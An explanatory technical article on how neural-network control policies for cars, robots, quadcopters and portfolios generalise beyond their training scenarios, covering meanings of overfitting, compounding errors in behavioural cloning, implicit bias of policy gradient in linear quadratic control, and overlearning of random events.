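# How well neural-network control policies generalise to scenarios they were not trained on

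## Control policies, scenarios and the meanings of overfitting

A control policy, or controller, is a rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does. A simple thermostat, for example, switches the heating on below 19 degrees. The rules for cars, aircraft, drones and robot arms are hard to write by hand, so engineers often use a neural network as the rule and set its adjustable numbers by training. Training covers a finite number of situations, but the machine will then encounter others. The policy generalises to the extent that the machine also behaves well in those.

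*A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) classes lane keeping and steering round obstacles as lateral control, which is usually handled by a network that receives camera images and returns a steering command. The image is the policy's observation and the steering angle is its action. The operation is closed-loop because each action moves the car and so determines what the policy observes next.

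A scenario is everything outside the policy that determines what happens in one run. For the car, that means its starting position and heading, the bends in the road, the obstacle's position, the behaviour of other vehicles and the gusts of wind. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) use "environment" just as broadly, for anything from an obstacle field to an object that a robot hand must grasp.

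There are two common ways to produce the policy. In behavioural cloning, an expert drives first, and each observation from the drive is paired with the action the expert took. Training then adjusts the network until its output matches the expert's actions as closely as possible. In reinforcement learning, there is no expert, and the policy itself drives, usually in a simulator. It receives rewards and penalties, say a small reward for every metre in the lane and a large penalty for a collision, and training adjusts the network towards behaviour that earned more reward. Kuutti and colleagues give the drawback as low sample efficiency, meaning that the policy needs a great many trials to learn. But a reinforcement-learning policy trains on the situations that its own driving leads to, while a cloned policy trains only on situations that the expert got into.

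### Training cost, expected cost and the gap

Write π for the policy and s for a scenario. One run of π in s has a cost C(π, s), for instance 1 if the car leaves the lane or hits the obstacle and 0 if it does neither. With n training scenarios s₁ to sₙ, the training cost is the plain average over them:

training cost = (1/n) × [C(π, s₁) + C(π, s₂) + … + C(π, sₙ)]

The expected cost is the average over all the scenarios that the policy might meet, each weighted by how likely it is. If D stands for that distribution of scenarios and E for the average over it, then

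expected cost = E[C(π, s)], with s drawn from D

and the generalisation gap is the expected cost minus the training cost.

Nobody can specify the distribution D for real roads. Majumdar and colleagues assume only that it exists and that the training scenarios are independent draws from it, which is enough to calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the expected cost. The more common method is to test the policy on scenarios held back from training. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of runs. If a policy's true success rate is 90%, a test on 100 scenarios has a standard error of three percentage points. If a second policy then scores 84% on another 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 scenarios each, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

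### Three things called overfitting

People who work on these systems use "overfitting" for at least three different observations.

One meaning of overfitting is a pattern in two loss curves. The training loss measures how badly the network predicts the expert's actions on the data it trained on, and the validation loss measures the same thing on recorded data kept out of training. As training goes on, the training loss keeps falling, while the validation loss often reaches a low point and then increases. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* attributes this increase to growing confidence: the model becomes surer of an imperfect fit, so its errors on other data get bigger. Because the validation loss is calculated without driving a car, the increase is evidence about how well a policy predicts the expert's actions, not how well it drives. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral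 Cloning Mystery*, found simulated robot arms whose success kept improving well after the validation loss had passed its minimum.

Overfitting can also mean a positive generalisation gap, where the policy does better on its training scenarios than on new ones. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces a version of this usage to the statisticians Efron and Tibshirani, who measured overfitting as how much prediction error exceeds training error. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) observes that some models are labelled "overfitting" only because their gap is positive, even though they predict new data well.

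The third kind is harmful overfitting, in which fitting the training cases further makes the policy worse on unseen scenarios. Only this kind is harmful in itself, and the other two can occur with or without it.

Sources often switch between these meanings. The *Overfitting* page of the engineering society IEEE first describes overfitting as a failure mode in which a model performs poorly on new data, then a few lines later equates it with the gap between expected error and training error. Curth is far more careful and uses the word only for damage, but treats an expected error far above the training error as the sign of that damage. Two invented policies for the car show why a large gap does not always mean damage.

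| | Success on training scenarios | Success on unseen scenarios | Training cost | Expected cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 99% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Policy B | 85% | 84% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Policy A is better than policy B even though its gap is nine times as large, because it crashes in 10 out of 100 unseen scenarios and policy B crashes in 16. The expected cost is the training cost plus the gap, so a policy with a small gap can still perform badly if its training cost is high. For example, a policy that always drives into the obstacle has no gap, because it crashes in every training scenario and every unseen one.

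To tell whether policy A suffers from harmful overfitting, we need to compare two stages of its training, which the table does not show. Suppose that halfway through training, policy A succeeded in 90% of training scenarios and 88% of unseen ones. The second half of training then widened the gap from 2 points to 9 but still improved success on unseen scenarios. If the halfway figures were instead 95% and 93%, the second half lowered success on unseen scenarios by three points. This would be harmful overfitting, and the engineers should have stopped earlier, even though policy A would still beat policy B.

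A model that fits its training data perfectly may still do well on new inputs. Textbooks often warn otherwise, and Curth argues that much of this intuition comes from a setting in which the test repeats the training inputs with fresh noise in the outcomes. In that setting, a model that fits perfectly has copied the old noise, and its expected squared error is always twice the noise variance. When the inputs are also new, as they are when a policy drives on new roads, the error depends on how the model behaves between its training points. Close fitting is therefore a reason to test a policy on unseen scenarios, but not enough reason by itself to reject it.

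### How small errors compound in closed loop

Most learning theory assumes that an error on one case does not affect the next, as when a network labels photographs. This assumption fails in closed-loop control, where each action affects the next input. If a network steers a car slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the road from nearer the verge. Good human drivers were seldom there, so the recordings used for training contain few examples of what to do, and the next steering angle is likely to be worse. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same process for robots generally: small errors lead to unfamiliar states, which lead to further errors.

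A cloned policy can therefore fail on the same road where the expert recorded the demonstrations. Its training loss is low because it predicts the expert's actions well from the expert's positions, but its training cost is high because it does not stay in those positions. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, adds a second difference. Recordings always show the task already under way, so no recorded example can reveal that a policy never sets off.

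The number of steps a policy loses to mistakes depends heavily on how quickly it recovers. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If it recovers at once, each mistake loses one step, and the average loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. If it never recovers, a mistake ruins that step and all later ones. The chance that step t is lost is then the chance of at least one mistake by that step, 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an average loss of about 37 steps. With the same error rate, a car that needs ten steps to get back into its lane loses about nine steps on average.

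Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned the pessimistic case into a general bound. Let a run have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's rate of disagreement with the expert in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The bound contains T² because there are T chances to go wrong, and one wrong action can spoil up to T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, because some problems do show this quadratic growth. In the example above, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 lost steps out of 100, which rules nothing out, but it is still useful for showing how losses grow with the length of the run. With an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, a run of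 100 steps loses about 4.9 on average and a run of 200 loses about 18.8, nearly four times as many.

Ross and colleagues also give the favourable case:

policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over right after it. The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only when the two disagree, so T replacements add at most uTε on average. The value of u is 1 for the car that recovers at once and about 10 for the one that needs ten steps. If the expert cannot recover from the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows as T².

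ε means different things in the two formulas. In the linear bound, it is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. So even on a forgiving road, the network must choose well when it is out of position, and plain behavioural cloning gives it hardly any examples of that. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, an expert gives the right action for every situation it reached, and the policy is trained again with those pairs added to the data. This cycle repeats, so an expert must be available throughout.

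Later theory has found conditions under which the performance gap between a cloned policy and its expert grows more slowly than the square of the run's length, and others under which it grows faster. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap grows only linearly, even if the expert cannot be consulted during training, under three assumptions. The expert is deterministic and follows a rule the network can represent, the network uses one set of parameters for all time steps, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability.

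Steering, however, is continuous. A network almost never reproduces the expert's angle exactly, so it is useless to count agreements and disagreements, as the milder results do. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that there are systems with continuous actions in which the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when the system damps disturbances on its own, because the demonstrations do not fully determine how the system responds, and a correction that stabilises one system can destabilise another that fits the same demonstrations. They also found that simple behavioural cloning limits the compounding of errors if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. In their simulations,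 policies that commit to several actions at a time limited it too.

These theorems cover the worst case and do not show that any particular car behaves so badly. They do show that the danger lies in the closed loop as much as in the network. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (Fabiani, 2026) bounds the generalisation gap for a broad class of systems. The bound depends on how far the learned rule changes when one training example changes, and on how strongly the closed loop then damps or amplifies that change. Two cars with the same network can therefore generalise differently because one has looser steering.

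### New scenarios and shifted scenarios

An unseen road may come from the same source as the training roads. If a simulator generated a thousand random roads for training and generates another hundred for the test, the test is new but the distribution is the same, and the definition of expected cost above applies as it stands. A policy that trained on dry motorways and then meets a wet mountain road faces distribution shift: the situations in use differ systematically from those in training. Call the new distribution D′. The rise in cost from training to use then has two parts:

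cost under D′ − training cost = (cost under D′ − cost under D) + (cost under D − training cost)

The second bracket is the generalisation gap, and training on more roads from the old source usually shrinks it. This may not reduce the first bracket, since a thousand more dry motorways may teach the network nothing about rain. Majumdar and colleagues extend their guarantees to shifted tests only by assuming a limit on how far D′ lies from D. Some such limit is unavoidable, because no set of motorways can guarantee performance on every possible road.

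The drift towards the verge is also a distribution shift, as Kuutti and colleagues note, but the policy's own actions cause it, even on familiar roads. A bad result on a mountain road may come from the road, the drift or both. Robustness is how little performance falls under disturbances, changed dynamics or unusual scenarios.

### Measures

Experiments in this field report different numbers, and a policy can look good by one and bad by another.

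- Success on held-out scenarios is the share of unseen runs that reach the goal, and it is the most direct estimate of what a user would get.
- The generalisation gap compares that result with the result on the training scenarios.
- The worst case is the highest cost over a set of scenarios or disturbances, for tasks in which one crash outweighs a hundred smooth runs.
- The probability of failure is the chance that a run ends in, say, a collision. Small values need many runs: 300 without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of 1%.
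- Speed given success is the average speed over the successful runs alone.

Conditional measures like the last one need the most care, because a policy that crashes in every hard scenario is averaged over only the easy ones. They can also help show where a policy fails. Cowling compared two robot-arm policies that succeeded in 38% and 73% of all runs. When only the runs in which the arm left its rest position were counted, the policies succeeded in 71% and 73%, so nearly all of the difference came from whether the arm started to move.

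## Linear controllers trained from a few starting states

A policy can solve every training scenario perfectly and still do badly elsewhere, because many policies solve the same training scenarios but behave differently in the others. In the simplest example, which can be worked out by hand, the scenarios differ only in their starting state and the policy is a small matrix instead of a neural network.

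### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a standard problem in control engineering. The state x is a list of D numbers, such as a cart's distance from its target and its speed, and the policy observes all of them. At each step the state changes by a linear rule:

next state = A x + B u

The matrix A describes how the system moves when the action u is zero, and the matrix B describes the effect of u. The cost of a run is the sum of two quadratic penalties over H steps: xᵀQx for the state x being away from zero, and uᵀRu for the effort of acting. The engineer chooses Q and R. If the run has no time limit, the best policy is also linear, u = Kx, so the matrix K fully specifies it.

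An engineer who knows A and B can calculate the best K directly. The alternative is policy gradient, which improves K in small steps. Each step runs the current K from the training starts, works out how the training cost changes with each entry of K, and makes the update

new K = old K − η × (gradient of the training cost)

where η is the step size. Reinforcement learning usually estimates this gradient from trial runs, but in the linear examples below it is exact.

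Now suppose that actions cost nothing (R = 0) and that B is invertible, so that an action can move the state anywhere in one step. The best policy then sends the state to zero at once, which engineers call deadbeat control. For a training start x₀ this requires

K x₀ = −B⁻¹A x₀

This equation fixes what K does in the direction of x₀ but not in the directions at right angles to it. Determining K for a state with D dimensions therefore takes D linearly independent starting states. With fewer, the problem is underdetermined, meaning that infinitely many matrices K reach the lowest possible training cost. Which one training finds then depends on the training algorithm. An algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

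Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* that most theory of policy gradient for LQR avoids this problem by assuming that actions are penalised and that starting states cover every direction. Only one K is then optimal. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) still makes the assumption about starting states.

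### One training start in two dimensions

Suppose the state has two dimensions and B is the identity matrix. The cost is the squared length of the state after one step plus its squared length after two. K starts at zero, so at first the policy does nothing. Training uses only the starting state e₁ = (1, 0), and the test uses only e₂ = (0, 1).

In the first system A is the identity, so the state stays where it is unless the policy moves it. A run from e₁ never leaves the line through e₁. If p is the length of the state one step after e₁, the training cost is p² + p⁴. This cost does not depend on what K does at e₂, so training never changes K's behaviour there, and the fully trained policy still does nothing from e₂.

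In the second system A swaps the two directions, turning e₁ into e₂ and e₂ into e₁. Write q for the length of the state one step after e₂. A run from e₁ goes first to p·e₂ and then to pq·e₁, so

training cost = p² + p²q²

Before training, p and q are both 1. The slope of the cost is 2p(1 + q²) = 4 with respect to p and 2p²q = 2 with respect to q. Because B is the identity, changing an entry of K changes p or q by the same amount, so one gradient step of size 0.1 reduces p to 0.6 and q to 0.8. The policy now performs better from a starting state it never trained on, because the training run passed through that state.

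| Gradient steps (size 0.1) | Identity: length after e₁ | Identity: length after e₂ | Swap: length after e₁ | Swap: length after e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The improvement at e₂ stops early because its slope, 2p²q, shrinks with the square of p. As the policy improves at e₁, it passes less of the state on to e₂. Once p is zero, the state reaches zero in one step and the run no longer visits e₂.

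The step size also affects which policy training produces. With a step of 0.25, the first update sets p to 0 and q to 0.5. With extremely small steps, q ends at about 0.75. All these policies have a training cost of zero, so we can't use the training cost to tell which one is best from e₂.

A penalty on actions can remove the ambiguity. Razin and colleagues analyse the swap system with equal penalties on state and action and no time limit. The optimal action then removes only about 62% of the state at each step, so the optimal run keeps alternating between e₁ and e₂ as it shrinks. To be optimal from e₁ alone, a policy must therefore act correctly in both directions, and only one K does. The same penalty does not help in the identity system, because the run still stays on one line.

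### How exploration limits extrapolation

Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both cases. They assume that the training objective does not penalise actions, that K starts at zero and that runs have a finite length H. Their main results also assume that Q is the identity and that B only rotates or reflects. To measure extrapolation, they average the squared length of the next state over the directions at right angles to the training starts. They divide this by the same average for a baseline controller that solves the training starts and takes no action in those other directions. A value of 1 means no extrapolation and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

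Their first theorem shows that exploration is necessary. Each gradient is a combination of the states visited in training, and K is a sum of gradients, so throughout training K assigns a zero action to any state orthogonal to all the visited states. If the training runs never leave the space spanned by their starting states, the measure therefore stays at 1. This happens in the identity system for every choice of starting states.

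The second theorem covers a system that moves e₁ to e₂, e₂ to e₃ and so on, and finally back to e₁. One training start is then enough to visit every direction. If H is a multiple of D and the step size is 1/(H²/D + H), policy gradient solves the training start and

extrapolation measure ≤ 4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

For D = 2 and H = 2, the prescribed step size and the bound are both 0.25, which matches the value q = 0.5 found above. Lengthening the run to H = 8 lowers the bound to 0.04, because the first run then passes through e₂ four times instead of once. For D = 5 and H = 5, the bound is 0.64. Extrapolation also depends on the cost. If the cost depends only on the first coordinate, extrapolation as measured by that cost is perfect even for short runs.

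This result differs from supervised learning, where, if many linear predictors fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the smallest sum of squared entries). In the control problem, the smallest-norm solution is the baseline, which does nothing in untrained directions. In the swap system with a step of 0.25, K has a squared norm of 1.25 and the baseline has 1. The extra 0.25 comes from the part of K that helps when starting from e₂.

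Real systems are neither identities nor perfect cycles, so the third theorem takes A at random, with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation 1/√D. A long enough run from almost any starting state then visits every direction. Razin and colleagues prove that a single gradient step improves extrapolation on average, by a fraction of at least ηH(H − 1)/D. However, the proof requires the step size η to be so small that the guaranteed improvement for D = 5 and H = 5 is about one part in 65 billion. The theorem therefore shows that extrapolation improves on average but gives no useful estimate of how much.

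The experiments are better evidence of how much the controllers extrapolate. With a state dimension of D = 5, runs of H = 5 steps and 20 repetitions, Razin and colleagues found no extrapolation in the identity system and substantial but imperfect extrapolation in the cyclic and random systems. Runs of eight steps improved extrapolation, but much longer runs made training unstable. The theory does not explain why random systems often extrapolated less than the cyclic one.

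Engineers should therefore choose training starts based on where the runs go, not only where they begin. For systems with random disturbances, *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments* (2025) similarly recommends generating the training runs with a control that explores the space well, because the learned controls are then more likely to work from a variety of starts.

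### From matrices to neural networks

The simplest neural-network controllers can have the same weakness. In *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026) study a network with one hidden layer that controls a system whose state, x, is a single number. The network's hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Without offsets, the network outputs the control u = K₁x when x is positive and u = K₂x when x is negative, however many units it has. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe prove that policy gradient very probably brings both K₁ and K₂ to their optimal value if the network is wide enough and the initial weights and step size are suitable.

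The proof assumes starting states on both sides of zero because K₂ can otherwise get no gradient. The gradient for K₂ is proportional to the sum of the squared negative states in the run, with later states counting for less. This sum is zero if every start is positive and the state never overshoots zero. If the state does overshoot, the run trains both sides, just as the swap system trained both directions.

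Razin and colleagues tested larger networks, with four layers of width 50, on two simulated non-linear systems. In the first, the policy had to balance a pendulum upright. They trained the policy from two starting states, half a radian to either side of upright, and tested it from five others, including one with the pendulum hanging straight down. After 100 steps, the policy had brought the pendulum to within about 0.04 radians of upright from all five.

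Good performance from the training starts did not guarantee this success. Razin and colleagues also trained a network of the same size with an extra term in its objective that rewarded the wrong behaviour from the five test starts. This network balanced the pendulum from both training starts but left it hanging down from all five test starts. Ordinary policy gradient did not find such a network, which Razin and colleagues attribute to exploration. An untrained network applies almost no torque, so the pendulum falls and the early training runs pass through the lower positions.

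The second system was a quadcopter with a 12-number state and four motor speeds to set. It had one simulated second to reach a height of 1 metre and hover there. The seven training starts were at heights of 0.75 to 1.25 metres, and the five test starts were at 0.5 metres. In the final states that Razin and colleagues list, three of the five test runs ended within 4 centimetres of the target height and a fourth ended at 0.88 metres. In the fifth, the quadcopter was at 0.5 metres and falling at 3.2 metres per second. They nevertheless describe the extrapolation as near-perfect. The average value of the control objective hides the fifth result partly because the objective gives squared speed only a hundredth of the weight of squared distance.

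The quadcopter did worse when it started further away. In a second experiment, which also tested starts from 0.25 metres, it was falling at 1.4 to 3.1 metres per second at the end of all five runs from that distance. A third experiment tested starts at new horizontal distances, up to 1.25 metres from the target line, after training with starts no more than 0.5 metres from it. All five runs ended within 20 centimetres of the target, but in three of them the quadcopter was still moving at 2 metres per second or more.

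The theory's simple account of exploration does not explain this third result. A falling quadcopter visits lower positions but not positions further to the side, yet the policy coped with those too, to some extent. Razin and colleagues conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration.

### Irrelevant inputs

A policy that observes a camera image instead of the state itself can learn to rely on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the task. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a policy trained on the video game *Sonic* that responded to the timer in the corner of the screen and to the clouds, because both change as the player advances. When the researchers blacked out the timer, the policy generalised better to new levels.

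They call this observational overfitting, meaning that the policy overfits to features of the observation that are irrelevant to how the system moves. To isolate it, they keep the dynamics and the cost the same in every scenario and change only how the state appears to the policy. Each observation has two parts. One shows the state the same way in every scenario, and the other scrambles it differently in each scenario.

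In a one-dimensional example of the mechanism, the next state is s + u, where s is the current state and u is the policy's action. The policy observes s and c·s, where c is 1 in half of all scenarios and −1 in the rest. It computes u = k₁s + k₂(c·s), and its loss is the squared next state after one step from s = 1. Training uses a single scenario with c = 1. The two inputs are then identical, so gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and ends at k₁ = k₂ = −0.5. The trained policy brings the state to zero in one step when c = 1, but when c = −1 its two terms cancel and the state doesn't change.

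Training has lowered the training cost from 1 to 0 and the expected cost from 1 to 0.5. The gap of 0.5 between them is overfitting, but it is not harmful, because the policy still improved on average. A better solution is k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 0, which works in every scenario. Training on one scenario of each kind finds it, because the gradients for k₂ then cancel.

Cancellation is harder when there are many irrelevant inputs. Song and colleagues ran a linear quadratic regulator with 100 useful inputs and 1,000 irrelevant ones. For the one-step version, they proved that gradient descent from random initial weights cannot remove the irrelevant component, so a generalisation gap is unavoidable. In the full problem, they found that the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs, so quadrupling that number would about double the gap.

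They then replaced the single matrix K with a product of several matrices, which is a neural network without any non-linearity. The product is still a matrix, so the larger network cannot represent any policy that the single matrix could not. Adding layers still reduced the generalisation gap, and so did widening a two-layer network. The overall matrix K was also smaller when measured by several norms. Song and colleagues report a similar benefit for non-linear networks on standard simulated control tasks with irrelevant inputs added.

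Contrary to the usual warning, larger models therefore do not overfit more here, and the cause must lie in how training proceeds. Song and colleagues tried to predict the gap with formulas from supervised learning based on the sizes of the layers. Most of these formulas failed, and some gave larger values as layers were added while the real gap shrank.

More recent theory by Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe gives a partial explanation. They show that training the weights of their network multiplies each step in K₁ or K₂ by the sum of the squares of the weights that determine that K, so the parts of the policy with larger weights learn faster. These differences in speed can change which policy training reaches when many fit the training scenarios, but only how soon training reaches it when just one fits.

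*Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (Sontag, 2025) covers the second situation, using linear networks whose training averages over a whole distribution of starting states. With one hidden layer, training reaches the optimal K from almost all initial weights. For one-dimensional systems, a larger imbalance between the two layers provably makes the cost fall faster. The extra layer makes training faster and less sensitive to gradient errors, but it cannot improve generalisation, because networks with and without it end with the same policy. The benefit that Song and colleagues found should therefore appear only when the training scenarios don't fully determine the policy.

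### When the system itself changes

Exploration cannot solve every problem of this kind. Robots in a fleet may differ in mass or arm length, so that A and B change from one scenario to the next. Suppose one system follows next state = s + u and another follows next state = 2s + u. To bring the state to zero in one step, the first needs u = −s and the second u = −2s. The best compromise for a one-step cost is u = −1.5s, which leaves the next state half as large as s in both systems. More training does not help, because no single K is right for both.

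Toso, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask LQG Control*, analyse this case for systems with noise and incomplete observations. They use policy gradient to train a policy on a sample of systems, and the policy acts on a record of recent observations and actions. They bound the policy's generalisation gap on unseen systems and its distance from each training system's own best controller. Both bounds depend on how much the systems differ. If engineers have to estimate the gradient from trial runs, training on more systems makes the estimate less noisy, but the policy is still a compromise among them.

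## Controllers that memorise random events in their training data

In the linear examples worked by hand, which had no random events, further training sometimes failed to improve the policy on unseen scenarios but never made it worse. When a system is subject to random changes in wind, traffic or market prices, a flexible network can fit the particular events in its training runs, and further fitting then makes the policy worse on unseen scenarios.

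### One steering correction in the wind

Suppose a car is x centimetres to the right of the centre of its lane. The policy observes x and makes a sideways correction u. A gust then pushes the car by w, so it ends up at x + u + w, and the penalty is the square of that number. The gusts average zero, have variance s and do not depend on x.

Write the correction as u = −x + e, where e is the policy's departure from simply cancelling the offset. Since the policy acts before the gust arrives,

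expected cost = s + (average of e²)

The best policy is therefore u = −x, which costs s.

Suppose a network is trained on recorded runs, each with its own start xᵢ and its own gust wᵢ. If the network is flexible enough to tell the starts apart, it can learn u = −xᵢ − wᵢ, which cancels every recorded gust and gives a training cost of 0. On a new run that starts very close to xᵢ, it makes the same correction, but the gust is different. Here e is −wᵢ, so the average of e² is s and the expected cost is about 2s.

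For example, suppose the car started 30 cm to the right of centre and the recorded gust pushed it 10 cm to the left. The memorising policy moves the car only 20 cm to the left, because the gust supplied the other 10 cm. If the next gust from that position pushes 10 cm to the right, the car ends up 20 cm off centre, whereas u = −x would have left it 10 cm off. This is harmful overfitting, because replacing u = −x with the memorised corrections lowers the training cost from about s to 0 but doubles the expected cost.

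A network that cannot tell apart k training runs with nearly the same start can at best cancel their average gust, which has variance s/k. If it does so, its expected cost on new runs is s(1 + 1/k) and its training cost is s(1 − 1/k).

| Runs averaged (k) | Training cost | Expected cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2s | 2s |
| 2 | 0.5s | 1.5s | s |
| 10 | 0.9s | 1.1s | 0.2s |
| 100 | 0.99s | 1.01s | 0.02s |

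Without wind, s and every entry in the table are zero. The recorded corrections then all lie on the line u = −x, so a network that fits them all exactly and interpolates smoothly is also correct between them. Fitting the training runs perfectly is harmful here only because the network also fits the noise.

More runs do not always help. Suppose the network interpolates linearly between neighbouring recorded starts. Halfway between two starts, it cancels the average of two old gusts, and the cost is 1.5s. Averaged over all positions between the starts, the cost is 5s/3. This average is the same for a hundred recorded starts or a million, because the network memorises another gust with each extra run. Extra runs help if the network is too small, or too constrained, to fit each one separately. In ordinary linear regression with p adjustable weights and n runs, the formulas above hold with k =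 n/p for new runs from the recorded starts, so the cost depends on the number of runs per weight.

### Overlearning

In *Deep Empirical Risk Minimization in finance*, Reppen and Soner (2022) describe nearly the same problem, using the example of a factory that must set its production after seeing only the first part of the demand. They call the general effect overlearning and prove that it can occur in decision problems with any fixed number of steps.

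At each step of a run, the policy receives only the current state and the latest random event. Information about later events leaks in during training. Suppose three recorded runs begin with wind speeds of 3.1, 3.4 and 3.7 metres per second. Each number occurs only once, so it identifies its run. Training can then set the weights so that an input of 3.4 produces the correction that suits the gusts that came later in that run.

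The proof takes, for each recorded run, the sequence of actions that would have been lowest-cost in hindsight. If no two runs share a random observation at the same step, a continuous function can map every recorded observation to the right hindsight action, and a large enough network can approximate that function to any accuracy. As the network grows, the lowest training cost it can reach therefore falls to the average hindsight cost. In all but trivial problems, this is lower than the expected cost of any policy that has to act without knowing the future. The trained policy doesn't know the future on new runs either, so its expected cost there cannot be lower than that of the best such policy. The theorem holds for any number of training runs, provided the network is large enough.

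Reppen and Soner tested for this memorisation on an investment problem with two periods. The investor sees each stock's first-period return and then chooses how much of each stock to hold in the second period. The second-period returns are independent of the first, so the best policy is to hold the same portfolio whatever the first-period returns were. A trained policy that changes its holdings in response to those returns has memorised random patterns in its training data.

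Reppen and Soner trained the network, which had three hidden layers of width 10, on 100,000 simulated paths. They scored it by its certainty equivalent, the sure payment the investor would value as highly as the gamble, and compared this with the best policy's score on the same data. The out-of-sample figures below are calculated from the in-sample results and gaps they report.

| Stocks and training | In-sample, relative to best policy | Out-of-sample, relative to best policy |
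|---|---|---|
| 10 stocks | +0.5% | −0.9% |
| 40 stocks | +3.7% | −4.2% |
| 70 stocks | +7.3% | −8.3% |
| 100 stocks | +10.1% | −13.5% |
| 100 stocks, 100 passes through the data | +25.8% | −85.7% |
| 100 stocks, 2,000,000 paths | +0.5% | −0.6% |

Except in the run with 100 passes, training stopped as soon as performance on separate validation data got worse, usually after four or five passes. Overlearning occurred despite this standard precaution. Without it, further training made the same network perform far worse on new paths. After 200 passes the average result on new paths was worse still, though it varied enormously between repetitions.

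The number of weights explains only part of the effect. When Reppen and Soner widened the first layer of the 10-stock network until it had as many weights as the 100-stock network, its gap was 4.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the 100-stock network. They suggest that paths with more stocks are easier to distinguish because their first-period returns are further apart.

With 100 stocks, more data cut the gap from 23.7 points at 100,000 paths to 10.0 at 250,000, 5.2 at 500,000, 2.4 at a million and 1.1 at two million. The gap is almost inversely proportional to the number of paths, as in the steering formula, where it is 2s/k with k = n/p and p fixed.

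Reppen and Soner also prove that, under mild conditions, as the training data grows and the network's size stays fixed, the training cost and the expected cost of the fully trained policy both approach the lowest expected cost that a network of that size can reach. This is consistent with the overlearning theorem, which fixes the data and lets the network grow. If both grow, the network has to grow slowly enough for this convergence to hold.

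He, Filipovic and Gonon (2026), in *Random Feature Neural Networks for Stochastic Optimal Control*, work out how slowly for a simpler kind of network. Its hidden layer keeps its random initial weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. With N hidden units for each output and n simulated paths, they prove under smoothness and boundedness assumptions that

expected cost − cost of a benchmark policy ≤ C × [1/√N + √(N(1 + log N)/n)]

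where C does not depend on N or n. The first term shrinks as the network gets wider, because a wider network can come closer to the benchmark. The second grows with the width, because a wider network can also fit more of the chance in the sample. The two balance when N is about √(n/log n), which for 100,000 paths is roughly 93 units if we ignore the constants. The bound then falls so slowly that halving it takes more than 16 times as many paths.

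In the experiments, these networks had an advantage over fully trained ones when there were few paths. In a comparison with matched width and training budget, the fully trained networks did best on both a linear quadratic problem and an option-hedging problem.

### Limiting the effect of a single run

One way to stop even a large network from memorising is to limit how fast its action can change with the observation. Suppose two recorded starts are 1 cm apart and their gusts were 10 cm to the left and 10 cm to the right. To cancel both gusts, the correction has to change by about 20 cm over that centimetre. Limiting the slope to a magnitude of 2 rules this out but still allows u = −x, which has a slope of −1. Reppen and Soner show that such a limit prevents overlearning once there is enough data, but they add that it is hard to enforce in deep networks and that good financial policies may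 need steep slopes, which increases the amount of data required.

Baros, Cohen and Reisinger, in *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments*, restrict the distribution of the weights instead. They use a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its r hidden units:

u(x) = (1/r) × [φ(θ₁, x) + φ(θ₂, x) + … + φ(θᵣ, x)]

Here θⱼ holds the weights of unit j, and φ(θⱼ, x) is that unit's contribution. The network is a set of r points, one for each unit. The mean-field view replaces this set with a probability distribution m over all possible units, as if r were infinite. The action is nonlinear in each θ but linear in m. If the system is linear and the cost is convex, the cost is therefore also convex in m, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

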